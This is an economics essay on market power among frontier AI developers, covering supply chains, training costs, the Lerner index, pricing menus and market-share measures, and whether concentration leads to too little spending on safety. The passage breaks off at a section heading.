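# Market Power and the Underprovision of Safety in Frontier AI

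## The markets for frontier AI and the economic terms used to judge them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop most of the models that businesses pay for, and they rely on a few other firms for chips and data centres. In the standard economic account, when a market has few sellers, prices rise, some customers go without, and innovation may slow. This account mostly leaves aside the harm that a frontier model can do to people who never bought it. The model's developer decides how much to spend on preventing that harm.

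### From chip to product

The supply chain starts with chip design. Nvidia, which designs chips but does not manufacture them, is the largest seller of AI chips. Its data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, and more than half of that came from the big cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Some of these cloud companies also design their own chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium.

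Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads the next stage. It is a foundry, so it makes chips to other companies' designs and earns its revenue from that work, not from finished computers or phones (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung in second place (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These shares cover chips for phones and other goods as well as for AI, but demand for AI servers helped keep TSMC's advanced production lines full.

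The chips go into data centres, whose owners control the compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Which company leads depends on the measure. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, had the largest share of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, at 26%, with Microsoft and Google behind it. Only about a third of that market was specific to AI, though. Counting AI chips alone, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. It also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total.

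Two of the three leading model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It measures each developer's computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and 1.2 million for Anthropic. Meta and SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, had less. The error margins are wide enough that DeepMind may have had the most capacity.

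The companies rank differently by revenue. In November 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $70 billion, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race, which seems hard to reconcile with Google's computing power or its customer base. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that gave Google about a fifth of business spending on models at the end of 2025.

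The company that trains a model need not be the one that runs it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Demirer, Fradkin and other economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, describes a supply chain that runs from model creators to "inference providers", which operate the computers that answer requests. The chain sometimes includes an aggregator such as OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes a customer's request to one of many models and takes a fee of about 5%. Anthropic runs its own service and also sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than twenty providers may compete to host an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

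Firms at the end of the chain build products on models, such as coding tools, legal research services and customer support software. No single firm leads, because these products are sold in many different markets. Brookings reported in March 2026 that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code had roughly equal shares of the coding tools market and together held over 70% of it. Cursor had built its product largely on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic was competing with one of its best customers.

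That is one of several places where the stages overlap. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells applications, while also renting computing to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity that belongs to xAI, another rival, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also sold about $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter. A firm in this industry may therefore be another's supplier, shareholder and competitor at once, so counting the firms at each stage probably overstates their independence.

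### How developers sell models

Software firms mostly buy access to AI models by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, at the same price of $8 per million tokens that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model produces. Suppose a law firm's software sends Astra a contract of 10,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 2,000. The contract costs 8 cents and the summary another 8. A second question about the same contract is cheaper, since OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for input it has already processed and stored.

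These price differences reflect the amount of computation involved. Demirer and colleagues explain that a model reads a prompt in a single pass but generates its answer step by step. Reusing stored input skips most of the calculation. Relative prices therefore track cost, but they don't show how far prices overall exceed cost, which is what matters for market power.

Subscribers instead pay a flat monthly fee, and extra use is free up to a limit. Subscribers to Anthropic's two higher plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.2 at no extra charge, while those on the cheaper Pro plan pay for it with metered credits, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*. Anthropic still bears a cost for each additional question that a subscriber asks for free within the allowance.

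Some access depends on the seller's approval or on a private contract. Apple arranged to use Google's AI models instead of paying to develop its own. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells it at Fable's price, but only to organisations it has vetted and to some business customers. Even ordinary customers are forbidden by Anthropic's commercial terms to use its models to build a competing product, and Brookings points out that Anthropic could interpret this as covering a coding or legal application as well as a rival model.

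All these arrangements share the same split in costs. Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays regardless of how many questions the model answers. The computing that goes into each answer is a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to answer requests. Press reports put its cloud bill that year at $16 billion, so roughly $8 billion would have gone on work that did not depend on the number of requests. The fixed cost recurs, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training new models.

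Average cost falls sharply as a developer spreads its development cost over more answers. A hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per answer to run has an average cost of $1.01 per answer over a billion answers, but two cents over a hundred billion. If the developer charged exactly its marginal cost of one cent, it would never recover the $1 billion, however many customers it had.

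Marginal cost is also hard to measure when chips are scarce. A chip answering one customer's question can't serve another customer or train the next model at the same time, so the marginal cost of the answer includes the value of that lost use. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year.

### The economic terms

A small airport might have only one café past security, where a coffee costs $1 to make. Each day, 100 travellers would pay $5 or more for a coffee, and 50 airport workers would pay up to $3.50. At $5, the owner sells 100 cups and makes a $400 profit. At $3, she sells 150 cups but makes only $300, so she charges $5.

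The owner's market power is her ability to keep the price above marginal cost without losing most of her customers. Economists often measure market power with the Lerner index, the share of the price that exceeds marginal cost, or (P − MC)/P. Hers is (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a buyer would have paid and what the buyer does pay. A traveller who values the coffee at $7 and pays $5 gains $2. Deadweight loss is the value lost when trades that would benefit both buyer and seller do not happen because the price is above marginal cost. Fifty workers a day go without a coffee that each values at $2.50 more than it costs to make, so the loss is $125 a day. The extra money that travellers pay is not part of this loss, because it goes to the owner.

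An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. When a household burns firewood, its neighbours breathe the smoke, but the price of the firewood does not include the harm to them.

A public good, such as the light from a street lamp, is not diminished by one person's use, and nobody can easily be excluded from it. A trained model meets the first condition, because copies of its parameters can serve any number of people without wearing out. It does not necessarily meet the second, because a developer can keep the parameters private and charge for access. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, conclude that giving a finished model away maximises consumer surplus, though they add that open release of highly capable models may carry safety risks. Their conclusion applies to models that already exist, and somebody still has to pay for the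 training and for the computing behind each answer.

Hidden quality means that the seller knows something about the product that the buyer can't check before paying, such as that a used car has a worn gearbox. Buyers of AI models face a version of this problem even with ordinary performance. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional tasks at 5% of the cost. Since the two models have the same price per token, the saving may come from using fewer tokens or from the test conditions, which OpenAI chose. FORSMILE advised testing the models on one's own work. Customers can check speed or accuracy this way, but it is much harder to check for rare and dangerous failures.

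A market failure, in the standard sense, is an outcome that some feasible change could improve for everyone if the losers were compensated. The café's $5 price looks like one. If the price fell to $3, the travellers would gain at least $200 in total, the workers would gain $25, and the owner would lose $100. The travellers could pay the owner $150, and everyone would be better off.

The word "feasible" matters in that definition because a seller has to cover her fixed costs. Suppose the owner also pays the airport $350 a day for her pitch. If she charges everyone $3, she makes $300 before the fee, so she closes and nobody gets coffee. A price above marginal cost is therefore not enough to prove a market failure when fixed costs are high, as they are for frontier models. There must also be an arrangement that serves the customers who are priced out and still covers the fixed costs. A staff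 discount would do this here. Travellers would still pay $5, workers would pay $3, and the owner would make $500 before the fee. Whether anything comparable exists for AI models depends in practice on whether sellers can tell customers apart and stop them reselling.

### What "safety" covers

Safety here means preventing harm from four kinds of event. Misuse is a person using a model to do damage, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Malfunction is a model failing at its task, such as giving a nurse the wrong dose. Loss of control is an AI system acting against the intentions of the people running it, who cannot readily stop or correct it. A system-wide failure is many connected or similar systems causing damage at once, as when thousands of firms rely on one model and meet the same fault. This definition excludes job losses caused by a model that works as intended.

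The cost of safety includes researchers' pay, compute for testing, and the sales a developer gives up by delaying a release or refusing a request. Safeguards sometimes block harmless work. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than the model before it, which benefits customers and suggests that the earlier safeguards were preventing some of their legitimate work.

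Safety is underprovided when a developer spends so little on it that one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and it includes harm to everyone affected, even the hospital's patients, who have no contract with the developer.

Concentration in these markets can harm customers by raising prices, leaving some of them without the product, and, over a longer period, weakening the seller's incentive to improve it. It is less clear whether concentration also causes too little safety or whether that is a separate harm. A small developer with no power over prices could still skimp on safety if outsiders bore most of the damage, and a dominant developer might spend more or less on safety than its smaller rivals. If the shortfall has its own causes, bringing prices down to cost would not remove it and could conceivably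 make it worse.

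## Why few firms reach the frontier and how secure their position is

Training is a fixed cost, so the number of developers that can survive depends on how that cost compares with what customers will spend. A simple hypothetical market illustrates this.

### How training costs limit the number of developers

Demand in this market is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the total quantity of AI service that developers supply. The developers' services are identical, and each additional unit costs 2 to supply. Each developer chooses how much to supply, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total amount supplied. Economists call this Cournot competition. The model suits AI developers because they have to reserve chips before they know what price they can charge.

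If a developer supplies q units and its rivals supply R, the price is 10 − R − q. Its profit before training costs is (8 − R − q) × q, which is highest when q = (8 − R)/2. With n identical developers, R is (n − 1)q, so each supplies 8/(n + 1). The price is then 2 + 8/(n + 1), and each developer earns 64/(n + 1)² before it pays for training.

| Number of developers | Profit of each before training | Same, in a market four times as large |
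|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 28.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose training a model costs 5. With two developers, each earns 7.1 and keeps 2.1 after paying for training. If a third joins, each earns 4 and loses 1, so one of them will eventually give up, even if the third developer's model is as good as the others.

Now suppose the number of customers quadruples. If training still costs 5, six developers can survive. The number of developers only triples because extra developers push the price down. If the cost of training has also quadrupled, to 20, there is again room for only two.

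The economist John Sutton explained in the 1990s why some industries behave like the second case. Firms partly choose their own fixed costs. A larger market makes it more valuable to have the best product, so each firm spends more on research or advertising, and its rivals have to match it or fall behind. The industry can then grow for decades without supporting more firms.

Frontier AI looks closer to this case. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year, though they leave open whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion a year, 5.4 times that of the year before, but finds only $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent developing models. Development costs have evidently kept growing along with the market. According to Brookings, Anthropic's chief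 executive, Dario Amodei, also attributes the small number of leading developers to the cost of development.

The calculation depends on how firms compete. If two developers with identical services undercut each other on price, the price falls to 2, neither recovers its training cost, and only one can last. Fierce price competition may therefore reduce the number of competitors over time. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to this kind of competition, because many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

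The frontier probably has room for somewhat more developers than it would if all models were identical, because a customer who prefers one model won't leave it for a slightly cheaper one. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use, and that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet drew their users mainly from older versions of Sonnet.

### Advantages that build on each other

Fixed costs can explain why there are few developers, but not why the same ones should stay ahead. Korinek and Vipra point to several advantages that a leading developer can accumulate. One is economies of scope, the saving from using the same asset for several products. A general model can edit text, plan a holiday and check code, and adapting it to each job costs much less than the original training. A rival that served only one industry would have to recover the whole cost of its model from that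 industry.

Data and talent are also scarce. Large technology companies hold emails, videos and documents that nobody else can use for training, and much of the public web has closed to data collection since the first chatbots appeared. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly replace this text with model-generated text, but doing so takes more compute. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so a new developer often has to pay a premium to hire them away.

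A popular model also produces usage data, which can help its developer improve the next version and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this loop real but modest. User data is not the main source of improvement, and ChatGPT, unlike a social network, does not become much more useful to one person when another joins.

The economist Joshua Gans shows that the feedback loop, in which data from users improves the model and attracts more users, can even favour the firm that is behind. If the first million conversations teach a developer a lot and the tenth million very little, a follower learns more from each new user than the leader does. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a popular summary of this work that Gans had Claude write, separates the data needed to train a model from the data needed to use it, such as a patient's records when a hospital wants a prediction about that patient.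 It also describes distribution as a barrier, because customers may stay with a worse model that comes with software they already use. Google and Microsoft have this advantage through their office software.

The last loop could matter most. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the developer with the best model may build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra argue that its lead could then grow until nobody can catch up, as long as further progress does not become difficult too quickly. If each improvement takes twice the work of the last, better tools may only keep the leader moving at its old speed. The loop also gives the leader a bigger advantage if it keeps its best model to itself than if rivals can buy access.

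Korinek and Vipra suggest that the AI market could develop as digital platforms did in the early 2000s, when many firms entered and lost money for years, and the one or few that survived earned monopoly profits. Some AI developers have already dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, which developed its own models, and paid $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of competing was a major reason for this deal and similar ones at Adept and Character.ai.

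### How often the lead changes

So far no developer has kept its lead for long. In the first draft of their paper, from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

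Customers also switched between developers. OpenAI's share of business use fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by the middle of 2025, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). Demirer and colleagues, using data from the marketplace OpenRouter, found that the most-used model usually kept that position for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens there at some point in 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software firms, which may switch more readily than a bank would. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

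In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib explain why leads should remain short. They rely on an estimate by Epoch AI's researchers that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Each further gain in performance also takes far more compute than the one before, so a developer with a fraction of the leader's budget can still come close. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months. Their main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending about $5 million to train a model better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million to train. The $5 million excludes the research behind the model, as critics pointed out and Goldstein and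 Salib concede.

This is good evidence that followers can copy last year's frontier cheaply, but weaker evidence that they can take the leaders' customers. Menlo Ventures found that open-weight models' share of American companies' tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), a Chinese report on the same survey, adds that their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Both can be true because open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. Businesses still pay more than five times as much per token for closed models, and 69% of their AI spending goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, up from 50% a year earlier.

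New developers have also entered mainly with open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 model developers on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, but the number selling closed models had stayed at ten since April. Turnover at the top has mostly changed the order within a small group. That group looks fairly secure, although none of its members can count on remaining first.

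### What the market shares measure

Frontier firms rank differently in almost every survey, and several of the organisations that publish the figures have a financial interest in the results. Menlo Ventures, for example, invests in Anthropic. Its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American executives. *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026), a Russian article about the report, notes that the market totals are estimates combining the survey answers with company accounts and other firms' data.

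The Decoder points out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. The firm's survey, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, covered 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million and found that OpenAI receives about 56% of large companies' spending on models. It is older than Menlo's survey, since the executives were still forecasting their spending for 2026. In each survey, the leading company was one the investor had backed, although the different dates and samples could explain this without bias.

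Ramp, which supplies corporate payment cards, counts how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Many of Ramp's investors also backed Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Ramp's data come from payments rather than executives' answers. However, Inc. Russia notes that Ramp's customers use more digital tools than the average firm and that the data miss free accounts and employees' personal subscriptions. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey that asked firms which platform they mainly use to build agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

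| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, November 2026 | $81 billion | about $70 billion | no comparable figure | Parekh |
| Business spending on direct access to models, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Large companies' model spending, forecast for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | The Decoder, from a16z's survey |
| Firms on Ramp that pay the developer, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | no figure | Inc. Russia, from Ramp's data |
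| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |

OpenAI is far ahead in users, with 1.2 billion a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Many of them pay nothing, so this lead is weak evidence of a lead in revenue. Revenue comparisons also depend on the period measured. Annualized revenue projects a recent month or quarter over a year, so a fast-growing company looks larger by this measure than by the revenue it has actually earned. Anthropic's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and OpenAI expects $35 billion for the whole year.

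Economists often condense market shares into the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Menlo's market-share figures for 2026 give 55² + 31² + 9², or 4,067, and the unlisted 5% of the market can add 25 at most. The figures for 2025 (40%, 27% and 21%) give about 2,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so the market went from the equivalent of about three and a half firms to two and a half in one year. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

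The index's accuracy depends on the shares used to calculate it. VentureBeat's survey gives a score between 1,800 and 2,400, depending on how the remaining share is split among the smaller platforms. Ramp's percentages can't be used in the formula because one firm may pay several developers and so be counted more than once.

The biggest reason these measures disagree is that a few customers do most of the spending. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's chief economist, reports that about 1% of firms account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. A count of firms gives a dentist with one subscription the same weight as a software company that spends millions, while a measure of spending depends almost entirely on the software company. Token counts give extra weight to agents, which produce 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and to cheap models used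 in large volumes.

Spending is the most relevant of these measures for market power because it shows where customers pay a high price even when cheaper models are available. But Menlo's figures for spending on model access leave out consumers, and they would not show the advantage Google gains by building its models into Gmail.

American companies' spending on open-weight models is also concentrated, with 61% going to Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But anyone with enough chips can run Kimi, so Moonshot has much less control over its price than Anthropic has over Claude's.

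### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. The usual examples are water pipes and railway lines. The invented market is also a natural monopoly, because a single developer would spend 5 on training while two spend 10 between them, yet two developers survive in it. Buyers are better off with two, but the second developer adds only about 4.4 to the combined gains of buyers and sellers, less than the 5 it spends on training. Duplicated training can therefore be wasteful even where competition is profitable for the firms and good for their customers.

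The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman believe that AI has the features of a natural monopoly. Their argument, as Goldstein and Salib describe it, is that a developer's average cost falls as it grows, and that the first developer to attract users gets a head start in collecting user data. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that governments should act before the market closes to new competitors, for instance by regulating prices or funding a public alternative.

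Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed costs alone do not create a natural monopoly. If one factory could make all the world's ping-pong balls, a second would be wasteful. But if demand exceeds the first factory's capacity, another firm may be able to build a second just as cheaply. This comparison fits data centres better than models. A developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips, but it can copy its trained model onto them without training it again.

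They also argue that training is cheap relative to the market. Some observers guessed that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. But the $1 billion leaves out research, failed experiments and work on the next model. OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on research and training compute in 2025, more than half of its expected revenue. A cost of this size could easily limit the market to a handful of developers, though not necessarily to one.

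The argument about user data is stronger. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on millions of users. Goldstein and Salib think this change and DeepSeek's success have made earlier analyses outdated, including a 2024 RAND report, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. But designing thousands of problems is itself a fixed cost, so reinforcement learning weakens the user-data loop without making it cheaper to enter the market.

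On the record so far, a lasting monopoly seems unlikely and a lasting small group quite likely. Even the present group may be larger than the market can support. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, while Anthropic lost $567 million, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Freedom Bunker. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses to investment in research and growth, not to earlier models failing to earn back their costs. This explanation offers little reassurance, because a developer has to keep investing to stay at the frontier.

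This forecast could prove wrong if customers lose interest in having the newest model. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* describes businesses that found they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks and turned to cheap Chinese ones for some of the work. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* adds that companies are finding it easier to switch models and have more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic when they negotiate contracts. In October 2026, the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21%, and their total spending on AI rose by less than 2%.

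## How market power raises the price and limits the use of AI models

According to an article from MIT Sloan, high markups are "all but inevitable" when so few companies sell frontier models. The size of the markup depends on how readily customers leave when the price rises. The economist Abba Lerner expressed this relationship as a formula in 1934.

### How a seller chooses its markup

Suppose a developer sells 1,000 answers a day at 10 cents each, and each answer costs 4 cents to run. If it raises the price by 1%, or a tenth of a cent, it gains about 100 cents a day on the answers it still sells, but loses 6 cents of profit on each answer it no longer sells. The increase would raise total profit if the developer lost ten sales a day, which would forgo 60 cents, but not if it lost twenty, which would forgo 120 cents. Ten cents is the most profitable price if a 1% increase would lose about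 17 sales a day, because the gain and the loss would then cancel out.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage of sales that a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%. Here it is about 1.7. In general, a small price rise dP on Q units gains the seller Q × dP, and losing dQ units costs it (P − MC) × dQ. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by P × dQ gives Lerner's rule:

(P − MC)/P = 1/elasticity

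The left-hand side is the Lerner index. For this developer it is (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6, which is also 1 divided by 1.67.

At the price a seller chooses, the elasticity of demand must be above 1. If it were lower, the seller could raise the price and earn more revenue while generating fewer answers. The pricing rule doesn't include the cost of training. A developer that has spent twice as much on training can't recover the money by charging more, because a higher price would reduce its profit. Training costs affect the price indirectly, by limiting how many rivals customers can turn to.

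### What a monopoly price costs

In the numerical example, demand is P = 10 − Q and each unit costs 2 to supply. If competition drives the price down to 2, customers buy 8 units. The first is worth almost 10 to them and the last is worth 2, so their surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × 8 × 8 = 32.

A monopolist would charge 6, selling 4 units for a profit of 16. At a price of 5 or 7, its profit would be 15. Lerner's rule gives the same answer. Raising the price from 6 by 1%, or 0.06, would reduce sales by 0.06 units, which is 1.5% of 4. The elasticity is therefore 1.5, and both sides of the rule equal two-thirds.

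The customers' surplus falls from 32 to 8. Of the 24 they lose, 16 goes to the monopolist. The other 8 is the deadweight loss, which nobody receives. It comes from four units that customers value at between 2 and 6 each but don't buy.

### Why a markup does not prove harm

This comparison leaves out training, which again costs each developer 5.

| | One developer | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 6 | 4.7 |
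| Units sold | 4 | 5.3 |
| Customers' surplus | 8 | 14.2 |
| Combined profit after training | 11 | 4.2 |
| Deadweight loss | 8 | 3.6 |
| Spending on training | 5 | 10 |
| Deadweight loss plus training | 13 | 13.6 |

The second developer makes customers better off by 6.2 but reduces the developers' combined profit by 6.8, so monopoly is slightly better if everyone counts equally. A government that cared mainly about customers would still prefer two developers. So would a government that counted everyone equally if training a model cost 4, because the total would then be 12 with two developers and 11.6 with one. The example also treats the two models as identical, whereas real customers benefit from being able to choose between models that are good at different tasks.

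Even a single developer could not recover its training cost at a price of 2. The lowest price at which it could is about 2.7. It would then sell 7.3 units and make about 0.7 on each. Its Lerner index would be 0.25, even though it would make no profit after paying for training.

If training cost 16, even the monopoly price of 6 would only just cover the developer's costs. Customers would still gain 8, but at any lower single price the developer would lose money and they would have no model. The markup is two-thirds, the same as when training costs 5, but here the developer needs all of it to break even.

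### Plans, tiers and allowances

Developers can cover the cost of training by charging a single price per token, but they also sell monthly plans, several versions of a model, and contracts under which a customer commits to spending a certain amount. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges customers differently for reasons other than cost.

A two-part price consists of a fixed fee and a price per unit. If the whole demand curve P = 10 − Q belonged to one bank, a monopoly developer could charge it 2 per unit plus a fee of just under 32. The bank would use 8 units, as it would under competition, and there would be no deadweight loss. But the developer would take almost all of the surplus, so the bank would be worse off than at a single price of 6.

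Developers rarely know how much a customer would pay. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) work out what a monopolist should do in that case. Customers in their model differ in how much they value accurate results and how many tasks they have. The developer can't observe either, so it offers everyone the same menu of plans and lets them choose.

A simple version of the problem adds two start-ups to the market, each with demand P = 6 − Q. Ideally, the bank would use 8 units and each start-up 4. Four units are worth 16 to a start-up, so the developer could sell it a four-unit plan for 16. The bank would then want this plan too, because it values four units at 32. The developer can discourage the bank from choosing the small plan by shrinking it. The developer's most profitable menu is 2 units for 10 or 8 units for 40.

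| | Best single price (4.7) | Two plans |
|---|---|---|
| Units the bank uses | 5.3 | 8 |
| Units each start-up uses | 1.3 | 2 |
| Developer's profit before training | 21.3 | 36 |
| Customers' surplus | 16 | 8 |
| Deadweight loss | 10.7 | 4 |

Total use rises by half, but every customer is worse off. The plans could still benefit customers if training cost 30, because no single price would cover that. The plans work only if the developer can stop the bank from buying several small plans or reselling part of its large one.

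Small customers may lose access altogether. If there were only one start-up, the developer would make more by dropping the small plan and charging the bank 48 for 8 units. At the best single price of 5, the start-up would buy one unit. Bergemann and colleagues reach a similar result for a much wider range of customers. In their model, the monopolist gives the customers with the highest values the efficient amount, gives others less, and excludes some of those with the lowest values.

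*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026), a later version of their work, derives a contract closer to current ones. The customer pays for a budget and divides it among different types of token, each priced at marginal cost. The developer earns its profit on the budget as a whole, so comparing token prices with running costs could miss much of its market power. The revised paper also considers a leading closed model that competes with open-weight ones, and concludes that competition changes how much customers use and which customers buy at all.

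### What has happened to prices

Demirer and colleagues collected prices for July 2023 to December 2025 from OpenRouter's website and archived copies of it. To compare models of similar ability, they used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. They then tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years.

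Customers mostly used the savings to buy better models. During 2025 the average price they paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

Three of the four authors published a new version of Demirer and colleagues' study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It uses only OpenRouter data, dropping the Microsoft data in the earlier paper, and again reports a thousandfold fall in price. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes a passage from it that gives three causes: developers learned to get the same ability from smaller models, better hardware and software made each model cheaper to run, and competition pushed prices down.

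The first two causes would lower prices even under monopoly, and prices can fall while market power grows. If the marginal cost in the numerical example fell from 2 to 1, a monopolist would cut its price from 6 to 5.5, but its Lerner index would rise from 0.67 to 0.82.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, attributes more of the fall to competition. It finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024, around the time of a price war involving DeepSeek and the release of OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini. But it estimates that productivity in running models roughly quadrupled during 2024, so lower costs probably explain part of the acceleration.

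The price gap between open-weight and closed models is better evidence about markups. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same test scores and similar features. Many hosts compete to run the popular open-weight models, so those models' prices are probably close to the cost of running them. Closed models face no competition from other hosts, and their prices rarely change after launch. Weighted by use, closed prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight prices.

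If a closed model cost the same to run as an open-weight model with the same score, a price gap of 90% would mean a Lerner index of 0.9. That figure is probably too high, because the closed model may be larger and more expensive to run, and part of the markup has to pay for training.

Cheap open-weight models also reduce the harm from high prices. Suppose a clinic values a frontier model's summary of a patient's notes at 9 cents. The summary costs 2 cents to produce, but the developer charges 10. With no alternative, the clinic goes without, and 7 cents of surplus is lost. If an open-weight model can produce a summary worth 6 cents to the clinic, and that summary costs 1 cent to produce and sells for the same amount, the clinic gains 5 cents and the loss falls to 2. The deadweight loss from expensive frontier models may therefore come largely from people using a somewhat worse model.

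It is unclear how many people are in this position. At the end of 2025, about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. Some of these customers would presumably have used the best model if it had been sold at cost, but others were translating text or answering trivia questions and had little use for it.

### Why the measured elasticity does not give the markup

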